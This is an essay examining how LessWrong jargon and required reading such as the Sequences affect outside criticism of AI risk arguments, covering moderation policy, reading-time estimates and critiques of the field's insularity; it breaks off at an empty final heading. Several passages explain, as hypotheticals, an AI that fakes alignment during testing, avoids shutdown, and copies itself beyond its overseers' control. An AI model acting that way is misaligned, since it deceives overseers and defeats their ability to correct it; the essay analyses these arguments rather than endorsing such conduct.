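# Specialized jargon and required reading as barriers to outside criticism of AI risk arguments

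## The vocabulary, the expected reading and the outside critic

Much of the case that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, even human extinction, was developed on a few online forums rather than in academic journals, by people writing mostly for one another. Over some twenty years they built up a jargon of words, and special senses of words, that most educated outsiders do not know. They also wrote a very large body of essays, and some of the jargon makes full sense only to people who have read those essays. The best known are the Sequences, which the American writer and AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky published between 2006 and 2009 and which became the founding texts of the forum LessWrong.

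An outside critic is someone who disputes AI risk arguments without having learned them on those forums, whatever their expertise in other fields. Such critics are often told to learn the terms and do the reading first. Defenders of this demand say it keeps the discussion accurate, while opponents say it protects the arguments from criticism. Others say that anyone who makes the arguments can and should restate them in ordinary language. How reasonable the demand is depends partly on what the words mean and how long the reading takes.

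### Where the vocabulary came from

Around 2001 Yudkowsky started SL4, a mailing list for transhumanists, people who hope to change the human condition radically through technology. According to the Alignment Forum's *History of Less Wrong*, the way its members reasoned annoyed and disappointed him. He tried and failed to teach people Bayes' theorem, the probability rule for revising a belief given new evidence. He then turned to AI safety research, made less progress than he wanted, and decided to teach the reasoning skills he thought the research required so that others could join in. This history explains why readers who come to LessWrong with a question about AI get lessons in reasoning.

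The course began on Overcoming Bias, a group blog where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson were the main writers from November 2006. In early 2009 Yudkowsky founded LessWrong, with his old posts as its first content. About half of the essays belonged to thematic series called sequences, according to the Alignment Forum's *Original Sequences*, and these gave the whole collection its name. *A Brief History of LessWrong* reports that activity on the forum declined in 2015 and 2016, and that a team under Oliver Habryka relaunched it in 2017.

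Two of the central terms come from academic philosophy. Bostrom (2012) set out the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper in the journal *Minds and Machines*. Professional alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, have since added more terms. Many of them post on the Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong. The LessWrong library now holds series such as *Risks from Learned Optimization*, *Embedded Agency* and *Value Learning* alongside Yudkowsky's. Some current terms, such as "deceptive alignment", come from this later work, so a critic would not learn them even by reading all of the Sequences.

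### One argument in two versions

The two sentences below are an illustration, constructed from claims that recur in the community's writing.

> Given orthogonality, an AGI can be extremely capable and still misaligned, and by instrumental convergence almost any terminal goal will give it reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown. Training may not fix this, because a deceptively aligned system would look safe until a distributional shift gives it an opening, and by then we are on the first critical try.

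In ordinary English the same argument might run as follows.

> A machine can be very good at reaching its goals without having the goals its makers intended, and this could be true even of a machine that does almost any mental work better than people do. Whatever its goal, it has a reason to avoid being switched off and to gain control of more money, computers and materials, because these things would help it reach that goal. Its makers may not be able to train the problem away, because a machine that has worked out what they hope to see can behave well during testing and stop when it meets a situation, unlike any of the tests, where it can get away with something else. If that machine is powerful enough, they will not get a second chance to correct it.

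The English version is a little over twice as long. Whether it loses anything depends on the term.

The term "orthogonality" comes from geometry, where a point can move along one of two perpendicular axes without moving along the other. Bostrom's thesis is that intelligence and final goals are similarly independent, so that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. This is a claim about which minds are possible, and it doesn't imply that an AI will have bad goals, or even that it probably will. English words such as "smart" and "wise" blur the distinction between intelligence and goals because they mix ability with good judgement. Yudkowsky complains about this in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 essay on the site of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. He thinks people hear "smart" and "intelligent" "largely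 as status synonyms", so that "superintelligence" suggests somebody with an extra degree. He writes "high cognitive power" instead, though he concedes that the phrase is awkward.

"Alignment" refers to which goals a system pursues, as distinct from how well it can pursue them. A program that gives bad medical advice because it lacks medical knowledge has a capability problem. A program that has the medical knowledge but gives bad advice because its training rewarded flattery has an alignment problem, which more knowledge will not fix. Writers differ on how much a system must get right to count as aligned. Yudkowsky sets a low bar in *AGI Ruin*, where he would accept an AI that carried out some enormous engineering task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people.

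The term "distributional shift" comes from statistics and machine learning and predates the forums. It means a difference between the situations a system learned from and those it encounters later. A system can pass every test and then fail in use because the tests resembled the training. Yudkowsky applies the idea to situations in which an AI's mistakes would kill everyone. Nobody can train an AI on those situations, so any good behaviour it learns in safe conditions has to carry over to them. "Deceptive alignment" is a reason it might not. Two systems could behave identically on every test, one because it has the intended goal and the other because playing along serves a different goal. The term refers specifically to the second system, which "unsafe" and "faulty" are too general to do.

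Yudkowsky uses "first critical try" to mean the first time anyone runs a system powerful enough that a failure would be beyond repair. The phrase is easy to misread as the first attempt of any kind, but developers may have had thousands of tries with weaker systems before that point.

Other terms only save space. "AGI" abbreviates "artificial general intelligence", an AI that can do most of the mental work people can do. A "terminal goal" (Bostrom writes "final goal") is something wanted as an end, not as a means. Philosophers have drawn this distinction since Aristotle, and most people draw it without help. "Instrumental convergence" is shorthand for a short argument. In Bostrom's version, sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because those help with nearly everything. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, an essay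 on the forum of the effective altruism movement, describes the same strategies as ones that help push the world in a given direction, almost regardless of the direction. A reader who has that sentence does not need the term. The sentence may even be more useful to a critic, because it shows which claims to question. A critic might doubt, for instance, that future AI systems will pursue any single goal persistently enough for the argument to apply.

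Yudkowsky has done some of this translating himself. In the 2022 essay, he assumes that readers know what orthogonality and instrumental convergence are and why they are true, and he advises anyone else to find a different introduction. MIRI's revised version, last updated in May 2025, opens with short definitions of both. Orthogonality is defined there as roughly the idea that AIs "are not automatically nice", and instrumental convergence as the idea that an AI need not hate people to hurt them. But the new definitions also use the terms "consequentialist means-end reasoning" and "paperclip maximizer", the community's stock example of an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips, without explaining either.

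### How much there is to read

The LessWrong moderators' guide for new users lists three versions of the Sequences: about 700 original blog posts, an edited book of about 400, and a selection of 50. The figure for the book is somewhat high. Rob Bensinger (2015), who edited the book, *Rationality*, listed 333 of the blog essays and 5 supplementary ones when he announced it. A commenter on the announcement put its length at about 600,000 words, and another reader compared that to *War and Peace*. The usual estimate for the original posts is about a million words. *Reading the sequences before starting to post*, a 2011 LessWrong discussion, puts them at more than a million without the comments.

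Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute, with most reading between 175 and 300. At the average speed, half a million words take 35 hours and a million take 70. The selection, LessWrong's *Sequence Highlights*, has an estimated reading time of 8 hours.

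| Version | Essays | Words | Hours at 238 words a minute | Hours for most adults (300 to 175 words a minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original posts | about 700 | about 1,000,000 | 70 | 56 to 95 |
| Edited book | 338 | about 600,000 | 42 | 33 to 57 |
| Selection | 50 | not given | 8 (LessWrong's estimate) | not given |

Some readers report shorter times. In the LessWrong thread *How long does it takes to read the sequences*, one person guessed 20 hours for the book from its page count, and another estimated about 22 hours of actual reading, mostly on the bus over a month. A third, who had a full-time job and a family, took about two months. Reading 600,000 words in 22 hours requires about 455 words a minute, which is far above Brysbaert's range and about the speed that Carver, an earlier reading researcher, assigned to skimming. The first two readers may be unusually fast, or their estimates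 may be off. The table also leaves out time to think. The reader on the bus spent roughly a quarter of the time thinking about the essays' arguments, and at that ratio an average reader would need 56 hours for the book.

This is a modest requirement for joining a field. US federal rules equate one credit with an hour of class and at least two hours of other work a week for about fifteen weeks, so a three-credit university course takes about 135 hours, three times as long as the average reader needs for the book. LessWrong's moderators make a similar comparison, noting that people at a mathematics conference will assume familiarity with calculus. *Yes a blog*, a LessWrong post in praise of the site, says that joining the conversation in philosophy "always required a serious exclusive study of the accumulated lingo".

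A critic, however, is usually not trying to join a field. Someone who disputes one claim in economics reads the papers that make it, and nobody expects them to start with a single economist's collected essays. The book of the Sequences is 32 times as long as even a long paper such as Brysbaert's, which has more than 19,000 words and takes about 80 minutes to read, according to the British Psychological Society's summary.

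Much of the book is also only distantly related to AI risk. Its twenty-six parts cover topics such as evolution, the use of words, self-deception and quantum physics, and none of their titles mentions AI. In a 2014 comment that LessWrong's moderators cite, Yudkowsky estimated that 60% of the Sequences consisted of standard positions, 25% of ideas that a determined reader could find elsewhere, and 15% of original ideas. A philosopher or statistician therefore has to read a lot of familiar material to find what is new to them. Some of the content, unlike calculus, is also disputed. One example, given in the 2011 discussion, is the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which Yudkowsky defends and physicists still argue over.

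The 42-hour figure may not be the right measure of the time and effort an outsider must spend before an objection gets a hearing. The moderators strongly encourage people to read the Sequences but do not require it. The forum's *Open Thread Winter 2025/26* links newcomers to the 50 selected essays, and one reader has summarised the whole book in *Rationality: Abridged*. The reading takes one working day if a critic follows the forum's current advice, and two working weeks if an opponent says "read the Sequences" and means all of them.

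### What a critic may be missing

A critic who is told to "do the reading" may not know the vocabulary, may not have read the texts, or may not know which objections people have already answered. Each gap has its own remedy, and a critic can have any one of them without the others.

Not knowing the words is the cheapest to fix. A glossary will often do, and Bensinger set one up for the book. A chatbot may do as well. Nerlich (2025), in *Public engagement with AI*, a blog post about the distance between AI researchers and everyone else, drew part of its account of alignment jargon from Anthropic's chatbot Claude. Some expressions resist this treatment because they are really citations. LessWrong's moderators expect people to know "Making Beliefs Pay Rent" and "Conservation of Expected Evidence", and both are titles of essays. The second of these stands for a piece of elementary probability.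 For a hypothesis H and a possible observation E,

P(H) = P(H given E) × P(E) + P(H given not-E) × P(not-E).

A person's current confidence in a hypothesis H must equal the average of their confidence after seeing evidence E and their confidence after not seeing it, weighted by how likely each outcome is. So if seeing E would count in favour of H, not seeing it must count against H, at least a little. Any statistician knows this, but very few would recognise the title.

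A glossary cannot replace reading the texts, because a critic can know exactly what the orthogonality thesis is and have no idea why anyone believes it. The community calls this gap inferential distance, the number of unfamiliar steps between what a listener already accepts and the claim in question. Reading is supposed to close the gap, but the texts do not always explain their terms. One reader complained to Bensinger that the book brings up probability distributions about 15% of the way through without first explaining them, and that newcomers could not understand a chapter title like "Bayesian Judo".

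The remaining gap is in critics' knowledge of the earlier debate. Suppose a critic proposes that companies should build only weak AI systems that could not hurt anyone. The proposal contains no jargon, and the critic might have read every essay from 2006 to 2009 before making it. Yudkowsky replies in *AGI Ruin* that a weak system does nothing to stop another developer from building a dangerous one some months later. A critic who knows this reply might answer that governments could stop the other developer, but one who has never seen it can only repeat the original proposal. Such replies are scattered across many years of posts and comments. In the 2011 discussion, one participant pointed out that Yudkowsky's essays had an index and that everybody else's posts since 2009 had none. LessWrong has since added a long list of topics with the posts on each, which helps a critic who knows what to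 look for. The forum's moderators may turn down a first post whose author seems unaware of earlier discussion. An "answered" objection in this sense is one that somebody has replied to, whether or not the reply is any good.

Lay critics usually have all of these gaps, and sometimes also lack the background to understand a technical definition. Nerlich writes that researchers' talk of "vector projections to decompose model activations" "might as well be ancient Greek" to most people, and defining the phrase does not help a reader who does not know what a vector is. This obstacle matters more for following current research than for judging the general case, because the argument about goals, resources and shutdown needs no mathematics. Familiar words can cause more trouble than unfamiliar ones such as "distributional shift", because readers who think they already know a term do not know to look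 it up. Nerlich notes that lay people may take "AI alignment" to mean making AI good or safe in some general sense, while researchers often have a specific technical problem in mind.

Machine learning researchers are in nearly the opposite position. They know what training does and what distributional shift is, in many cases better than the people on the forums. Yudkowsky addresses some of *AGI Ruin* directly to them, comparing the missing solutions to ReLU, a very simple component of neural networks that the field took decades to discover and adopt. But they may not know the older, more philosophical vocabulary about ends and means or the record of earlier replies, which a machine learning degree doesn't teach.

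Scholars from other fields often know parts of the argument under other names. An economist will know expected utility, and a philosopher will know the distinction between ends and means and probably also Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when a reliable predictor has anticipated the choice, which LessWrong members use as shorthand in arguments. Much of the reading is familiar to such critics, and the difficulty is finding the parts that are new. Some insiders also see the expertise itself as an obstacle. In August 2025 Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, published a LessWrong post titled "Four ways learning Econ makes people dumber re: future AI". The post criticizes economists' training, so a glossary or reading list would not answer it.

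## The case for shared terms and prior reading

People who ask critics to read first usually begin by pointing out that a sound argument on any subject can seem ridiculous to a listener who lacks the background for it. If outsiders disbelieve AI risk arguments for this reason, their disbelief is weak evidence against the arguments, and more background is the obvious remedy.

### Why a correct argument can sound absurd

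Yudkowsky made this point in October 2007 in *Expecting Short Inferential Distances*, one of the essays in the Sequences. He begins with prehistoric bands of at most 200 people, who had no writing and shared almost all their background knowledge. Someone who found a new oasis had to tell the others where it was, but not what an oasis is or why they might want water. Listeners could therefore assume that anyone who made a claim without obvious support was a liar or an idiot, and speakers could assume that anyone who missed an obvious point was stupid or being difficult. Yudkowsky thinks people still make both assumptions, although a modern scientific conclusion may be a hundred steps away from anything the audience already accepts.

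His example is a biologist who defends evolution as the simplest explanation. This works on a physicist, whose training has shown how much simple explanations have achieved since Newton. Most other people find the remark mildly interesting, and think a biologist who treats it as decisive is arrogant. The biologist concludes that there is no point in talking to nonscientists. Neither the biologist nor the listener notices that the biologist hasn't explained why simplicity should count in a theory's favour.

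Yudkowsky gives no evidence for his account of prehistory, but his argument depends only on the familiar observation that people who know a subject well forget what it was like not to know it. LessWrong's *Inferential Distance* defines the distance as always being between two particular people and about a particular item of knowledge. A physicist may be close to a biologist on evolution and far from an economist on inflation, so a very learned critic can still be many steps from an argument about AI.

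The claim that people might be unable to switch off a dangerous AI shows how this happens. The argument, familiar in outline, has at least four steps.

1. Some AI systems will choose actions because of the results they expect from them.
2. Being switched off would prevent those results, so such a system has a reason to avoid it, even without fear or a survival instinct.
3. If it understands people well, it can foresee that they will switch it off once they see it misbehave.
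4. It therefore has a reason to behave well until they can no longer stop it, for example because copies of it are running on computers they do not control.

A listener who hears only the conclusion of an AI risk argument will probably imagine a machine that wants to live, as in a film, and reject the conclusion for that reason. Each step of the argument is open to dispute, but the listener has to hear a step before disputing it.

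Modest disagreements about each step of a long argument can produce a large disagreement about its conclusion. Suppose an argument has ten steps, and a listener gives each one an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The whole argument then has a probability of 0.8^10, or about 11%. A speaker who gives each step 98% arrives at about 82%. A gap of 18 percentage points on each step is enough for the listener to find the argument far-fetched while the speaker finds it convincing. This should worry the speaker too, because someone who has repeated an argument for years may have become surer of each step than the evidence allows.

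Yudkowsky advises people explaining an idea to begin with beliefs their listeners share and to supply every step from there to the conclusion. He also warns them not to hint that they have special background knowledge, because the audience will find this condescending. Anyone who answers an objection with only "read the Sequences" ignores both pieces of advice. But if the pathway is long, somebody has to write it out at length, as Yudkowsky attempted to do in his essays.

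One LessWrong commenter suggested that when an expert's argument seems to have gaps, or even seems ridiculous, listeners should consider a missing explanation much more likely than a real flaw. This is sensible advice for a physics student, but how far it applies to AI risk depends on how reliable the people making the arguments are, which is part of what outside critics dispute.

### What a name adds

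Prior reading teaches people the steps that an argument leaves out, and shared terms let them use those steps without repeating them. Defenders of jargon argue that besides saving words, a name makes an idea easier to recall and to combine with others. "Deceptive alignment", for instance, would be very awkward to discuss if people had to spell out "alignment" each time. Names can also help people pinpoint a disagreement. A critic might write, "I accept orthogonality, but I doubt that instrumental convergence applies to systems trained on human writing." A reader who knows both terms can see at once which claim to defend.

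An unfamiliar word also shows readers that there is something to learn. One member of the effective altruism forum gave this as a reason for deliberately using dense jargon. Readers may mistake a new idea in ordinary words for an old one, but they will certainly notice a word they don't know. Even *Against jargon* (2017), a post on the philosopher Amanda Askell's blog, concedes that terms can help newcomers in this way, though only for a community's central ideas. The post also accepts that learning a field's language is sometimes worth the effort, as in mathematics. By that standard, "orthogonality" and "instrumental convergence" are probably worth learning.

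### What LessWrong asks of newcomers

In 2023, when interest in AI was bringing many new users to LessWrong, its moderators wrote several statements about required reading. Some of these were only drafts or comments, and the site has no single rule.

In April 2023 Raemon, a LessWrong moderator, announced stricter standards in *LW Team is adjusting moderation policy*. Raemon wrote that the site expects participants to have absorbed the principles in the Sequences, but that people could sometimes join a discussion of a specific point without that background and learn the norms as they went. Raemon advised those who were getting downvotes and had not read the Sequences to start with a selection of 50 essays. The post compared the forum to a university, which has a place for undergraduates but does not admit everybody.

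The forum's guide for new users is gentler. Besides the comparison with calculus at a mathematics conference, it mentions a literature club whose members have probably read a few Shakespeare plays and a baseball club whose members know the rules. It says newcomers don't need to know every idea discussed on the site, but it advises them to show that they know the existing arguments on their topic. It sets an especially high standard for new users who write about AI.

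A moderator's comment below the April announcement gives the most specific advice about AI. The suggested reading is the *Superintelligence FAQ* by the blogger Scott Alexander, the orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses, Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin*, and a response to it by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The list includes some disagreement with Yudkowsky, though from a fellow insider. The comment advises people whose AI posts were rejected to spend about 16 hours on background reading and 4 hours thinking seriously about one open question before trying again. Those 20 hours are about a seventh of the work in a three-credit university course.

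Ruby, another moderator, drafted an explanation for people whose submissions the site had rejected. The first reason listed was failure to acknowledge or build on well-known responses and objections. In the replies, a participant who was helping decide which posts to approve did not want to require reading all half a million words of the Sequences, but thought that mistakes the Sequences would have taught someone to avoid could be grounds for rejection.

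| What the statement asks | Who wrote it, and when | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Absorb the principles in the Sequences | Raemon, April 2023 | Announcement by the site's team |
| Spend about 20 hours reading and thinking before trying again on AI | A moderator, April 2023 | Comment, offered as a current view |
| Build on well-known responses and objections | Ruby, April 2023 | Draft in a comment |
| Know some central concepts; reading the Sequences is encouraged | The lead moderator, 2023 | Published guide |
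| Address relevant earlier discussion | Ruby and Raemon, 2023 | Standard rejection message |

The last row comes from LessWrong's *[New] Rejected Content Section*, where the moderators described how they review every new user's first post or comment. Their standard rejection messages included ones for introductory-level material about AI and for missing "rationality basics". They began publishing what they rejected, usually with a reason, so that anyone could check their decisions.

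AI-written submissions have since led to more rules. LessWrong now bars first-time writers from using any AI-generated text. Under a policy from early 2026, established users must put such text in marked blocks, and software rejects posts that score above a threshold on a test for AI writing. According to LessWrong's announcement, the moderators lowered that threshold but left the quality standard for new users unchanged. The EA Forum (2026) took a milder approach in July and began labeling posts automatically based on a similar test.

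LessWrong's moderators say that readers want to know what a person thinks. An author who can defend a confident sentence only by saying that a chatbot wrote it was not stating their own belief. One commenter added that writing something yourself is a "proof-of-work", evidence of effort that AI removes. But the ban disadvantages outsiders, who might otherwise use a chatbot to put an objection into the forum's language. One user pointed out that a comment written with help from the chatbot Claude had 13 upvotes, while their own unaided comment in the same discussion had 1. Two comments prove very little, but they illustrate the approval a critic may lose by not writing in the forum's style.

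### The cost of answering the same objection

The practical case for prior reading is that it saves time for the people who answer critics. A critic can write in a few seconds that people can just unplug a dangerous computer. Answering with the four steps above might take a quarter of an hour, and the next critic will probably not have seen the reply. A participant in the April 2023 discussion described a few dozen people arriving every day who had started thinking about AI two weeks before. Two dozen replies at a quarter of an hour each would take six hours a day. The site's team is small, and other members answer in their spare time.

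The best-informed members may also stop replying. One user in the LessWrong discussion said one reason they stayed out of most threads was that too many conversations would consist of explaining something obvious to anyone who had read the Sequences. Another user pointed out that most posts already received almost no comments, so a higher bar for commenting might reduce discussion further. Both could be right, since the site might lose poor comments from newcomers and gain a smaller number of good ones from regulars.

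However, the shortage of time does not justify requiring critics to read all of the Sequences. The easiest way to deal with a repeated objection is to write one good reply and send everyone to it, which takes each critic perhaps ten minutes to read. Raemon admitted that LessWrong often could not do this because "the basics" were not well indexed. As a result, a critic might have to search through several hundred essays to find the relevant reply.

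Participants in the same discussion distinguished repeating an old argument from challenging a basic assumption. One commenter's examples of repetition were "just unplug it" and the objection that the "no free lunch" theorems make general intelligence impossible. These mathematical theorems show that no learning method beats the others when averaged over all possible problems. (The usual reply is that the real world contains only some of those problems, and people manage to learn in it.) The commenter thought it reasonable to send such critics to the existing replies, but wanted the rules to make clear that newcomers could question the community's assumptions. Someone defending the draft answered that this was already its intention. Raemon similarly argued in the announcement that people should be able to question every basic assumption, but that they need to understand why others hold it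 to do so productively.

For example, a critic might grant that an AI would have a reason to copy itself but argue that it could not do so unnoticed, because a very large model needs specialised hardware whose owners would see the traffic. This critic still believes that people could unplug the machine, but has now challenged the fourth step and given a reason. Ruby's draft encourages this kind of criticism, and advises critics to attack the reasons behind a common view as well as the view itself. Such an argument would probably be welcome, since the moderator who recommended 20 hours of work also wrote of being "fairly excited" about anyone who could refute individual claims in *AGI Ruin*.

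The same moderator conceded that the requirement might look like a "Gish gallop", a debating tactic in which one side makes so many arguments that the other cannot answer them all. The moderator said this was partly because many arguments for catastrophe are alternatives to one another, so refuting one does not refute the others. But somebody who came to debate a single point would also have to absorb the ideas of the Sequences, by reading them or following the forum for a long time, and the moderator's response to this complaint was "Alas, that's just how it is."

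Raemon was also uneasy about turning critics away, and wrote that there is "something sketchy about rejecting criticism" and that groupthink is an obvious danger. Ruby saw a trade-off between accepting bad submissions and rejecting good ones. If ten times as many newcomers arrived, Ruby thought, the site might have to reject many more good submissions to avoid being swamped by bad ones. The moderators therefore expect to turn away some good criticism, and outsiders can look for it in the public record of rejections. One reader who browsed the record in 2023 found introductory questions, long AI stories, an article in Chinese and a message from someone who heard voices at night. If that sample is typical, serious criticism makes up a small part of what the moderators reject, but one reader's impression cannot establish that.

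In 2021 Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who works on AI safety, extended a similar diagnosis well beyond the forum, claiming that many sceptics of AI risk do not know the literature. This could be true of distinguished machine learning researchers as well as newcomers, and surveys can measure how familiar sceptics are with the arguments. Even if Yampolskiy is right, his diagnosis can explain why people object but does not show that they are wrong, because someone who has read nothing could still raise a correct objection.

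### Keeping people out on purpose

Most defenders of jargon regard its effect on newcomers as an unfortunate side effect, but a few think it is useful. In 2012 a LessWrong member complained in a post that the forum was not exclusive enough, and wished that people would enforce the required reading more strictly. The member also wanted readers to agree with the Sequences "in a horrifying manner", a joke at the expense of people who called LessWrong a cult. Unlike most of the forum's jargon, the word "phyg" existed only to keep outsiders from understanding. Members wrote it in place of "cult", moving each letter thirteen places along the alphabet, so that search engines would not connect "cult" with the site.

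The complaint contains a better argument than its tone suggests, which is that a barrier helps serious critics. The member knew that some people had read everything and still had intelligent criticisms, but found it hard to tell them from newcomers repeating that a clever AI would surely know right from wrong better than people do. The member therefore ignored all such discussions and missed "a lot of good stuff". If every critic has visibly done the reading, regular members have a reason to listen to all of them.

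In later comments, one person valued jargon partly because it keeps out casual outsiders, makes a group harder to take over, and allows more trust inside it. But the same person was having second thoughts, because bluffing is easy in a group where everyone accepts incomprehensible language. A self-described newcomer wanted people to feel "a little intimidated" before they replied to posts. The newcomer wrote that popular explanations of physics lead many readers to think they can debate with people who understand the subject deeply. Another commenter had found that people who pretend to be experts often give themselves away by misusing a technical term.

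Correct use of jargon is a less reliable sign that someone has done the reading than it was in 2012. A chatbot can supply the right words to a critic who has read nothing, and LessWrong's moderators say they have found AI-written submissions increasingly hard to recognise. Requiring jargon also favours people with free time and enthusiasm as much as people who understand the subject. A busy statistician with one good objection has more reason to give up than a student who enjoys the forum, and the group may then miss the criticism it most needs.

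### Is it like calculus?

The most natural defence of expecting critics to learn the terms and do the reading is a comparison with mathematics. Few people object when mathematicians decline to explain calculus to every visitor at a conference. But calculus has several features that the Sequences lack.

Many authors have written calculus textbooks, and they broadly agree on what a beginner needs and in what order, so a student who dislikes one book can learn the same material from another. The Sequences are one man's essays. Other people have selected and summarised them, but readers have no comparable choice of independent courses.

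Calculus also has exams, which a student can pass while hating the subject or disbelieving the teacher's philosophy of mathematics, so the result shows whether the student has understood. LessWrong has no such test. In the 2023 discussions, several users proposed quizzes, and one was trying to build an automatic test with a language model. Another user expected that test to measure how well people could imitate the essays. Without an exam, a critic who is told "you have not understood" has no test result to show otherwise.

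The most important difference is that people outside mathematics test calculus independently by using it. Engineers rely on it to predict how much weight a bridge can carry, and they would notice if it regularly gave wrong answers. Some of the forum's required background, such as probability theory, is tested in a similar way because statisticians and insurers use it too. But nobody can check a claim about how a superhuman AI would choose its goals against a long record of such machines. If the claim were wrong, outsiders who used it in their own work might not find out.

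An academic posting as Portia in the LessWrong discussion made a related complaint, saying that the community's ideas were spread over many long and often outdated texts and were harder to get at than academic knowledge. Portia also said that forum members resented academics who ignored them for lacking degrees or peer-reviewed papers, but then set up a similar barrier themselves. Portia added that explaining basic ideas to outsiders would help members find mistakes in those ideas.

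The best reply is that the comparison is about the need for shared background, not whether the forum's ideas are true. A literature club expects its members to have read Shakespeare because the conversation would otherwise stop every few minutes. Philosophy seminars also assign reading, though philosophical ideas can't be tested the way engineering designs can. A young field with poor textbooks has a strong reason to write better ones, but in the meantime its members still need some common background to get beyond the first question. One participant answered Portia along these lines, arguing that members can take the time to explain things while newcomers are few, but not when newcomers threaten to outnumber them.

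This reply is a convincing defence of a forum's expectations for the people who post there. It is a much weaker defence of dismissing a newspaper article or journal paper because its author has not read the Sequences. Such a critic only needs to give an accurate account of the argument they are criticising.

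## The case that jargon and reading lists shut out criticism

Opponents of required reading argue that, besides wasting critics' time, it affects which critics stay in the discussion and therefore how strong the criticism looks to everyone else there. If most sceptics give up partway through the reading, insiders will mainly meet well-read people who agree with them and poorly informed people who don't. The insiders will naturally conclude that knowledge leads to agreement, even if the arguments about AI are bad.

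### A request for a summary

In August 2010 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on LessWrong as XiXiDu and was a donor to the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (which later became MIRI), asked whether he should believe the institute. He could follow many of its arguments individually, but he could not tell how much confidence they deserved as a whole, because the estimates seemed to rest on one another rather than on data. He asked for outside review and, in the discussion that followed, for a summary like those available on climate change or a counterpart to Talk.Origins, a website that answers creationist objections to evolution. He wrote that if he first had to finish his formal education, then the background reading, and then all of LessWrong, he might as well not donate for the next half decade.

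Kruel included LessWrong's view of quantum mechanics among his examples of overconfidence. Yudkowsky answered that Kruel would see how solid that view was if he read the essays on it. He added that he first needed to know whether Kruel had done the reading and found it unconvincing, or had not done it. Another member asked Yudkowsky to point to specific essays instead of expecting critics to read everything. Yudkowsky replied that the arguments for his claims were simple, and that most of the length went into refuting mistaken objections. He then gave several of the arguments in a sentence or two each. He argued that AI is dangerous because most possible artificial minds are unfriendly to people, and most of the obvious ways to build a friendly one fail.

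One reader realised that this "executive summary" had been missing. Another objected at once that most possible artificial minds would be neither friendly nor unfriendly. A critic might also ask why the proportion of possible minds matters, since developers do not pick a mind at random. Yudkowsky may have had good answers to both points, but they were easier to raise against one sentence than against a million words of essays.

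Volunteers at RationalWiki, a site that criticises pseudoscience, made the complaint more rudely. They noted that the Sequences are about twice as long as *The Lord of the Rings*, and concluded that "You should try reading the sequences" is how LessWrong members say "fuck you". A LessWrong member who had read about 20% of the essays quoted this with approval, and someone replied that the member should try reading the other 80%.

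The joke is unfair to people who recommend the essays because they learned from them. But a critic who is told to read them cannot tell whether this is a recommendation or a dismissal, since the words are the same. The person giving the advice could remove the doubt by naming one relevant essay.

The same discussion led somebody to ask on a physics question-and-answer site whether the quantum essays were reliable. A knowledgeable user who skimmed most of them found no glaring errors, but thought they were too long for the insight they offered. When another member suggested getting a similar review of the arguments about AI, someone replied that it would be less valuable because AI risk had no established body of knowledge to compare them with. This fairly explains why Kruel's request was harder to meet than a request about climate change. It also means that newcomers had no independent advice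 on whether the reading was worth their time.

### A field that mostly reviews itself

Fifteen years later, critics made a similar complaint about a whole research field. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the reporter Celia Ford describes how AI safety researchers built their own system for training people, funding projects and publishing results, largely outside universities. One funder, Coefficient Giving, has put more than $205 million into the field since January 2024. It is also the main funder of Transformer, so the publication has close ties to the field it is criticizing.

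Ford explains why researchers avoid academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, said even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier of AI "is like three years in the rest of the world". Peer review in computer science also works badly because overworked academics increasingly leave it to chatbots. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has collected other reasons from researchers outside universities. Some said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, and others said they did not know how to write machine learning papers.

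Krueger's list suggests how a private vocabulary survives. Academic referees may not know an author's terms and can send the paper back until it explains them. On a forum, an author needs only readers who already know the terms, because the others leave without saying why. The Alignment Forum is stricter still, since members must first earn "significant trust" from existing members, and working professionally on alignment is not enough.

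Isolation harms insiders too. Ford reports that researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text, complain that newcomers from AI safety keep rediscovering existing methods. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics about research with human subjects. Technical researchers tended to value such research less than others did and to collaborate less across disciplines, partly because they were unfamiliar with its methods. People who tell outsiders to read more may therefore be dismissing a literature they have not read.

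Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues give the most detailed academic account of the AI safety community in *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024). They examined its web forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions. They argue that people interested in effective altruism, the far future and human extinction have merged into a single community, in which recruiting members and producing knowledge support each other. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and then takes a job building language models. At each stage, the people who teach the student the arguments are also friends or future colleagues.

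*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) draws on this study for its concerns about shared jargon, reliance on reputation and a monoculture of ideas. Navaie also checked ten alignment papers for outside scrutiny and found that none cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central result. Only one person coded the papers, and with a sample of ten, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28%. The sample has no comparison group, so independent checks may be just as rare in the rest of machine learning.

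The study is relevant because it identifies who has been checking the arguments, and most of those people had strong social reasons to find them convincing. A description of how a community recruits people cannot show that its beliefs are false, since medical schools also combine teaching, friendship and careers.

Academic critics also use jargon. When a LessWrong member posted the abstract and introduction of the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which use terms such as "epistemic culture", the first commenter could not find the main point. The other two comments were an apology from the poster and a suggestion about formatting.

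### Who finishes the reading

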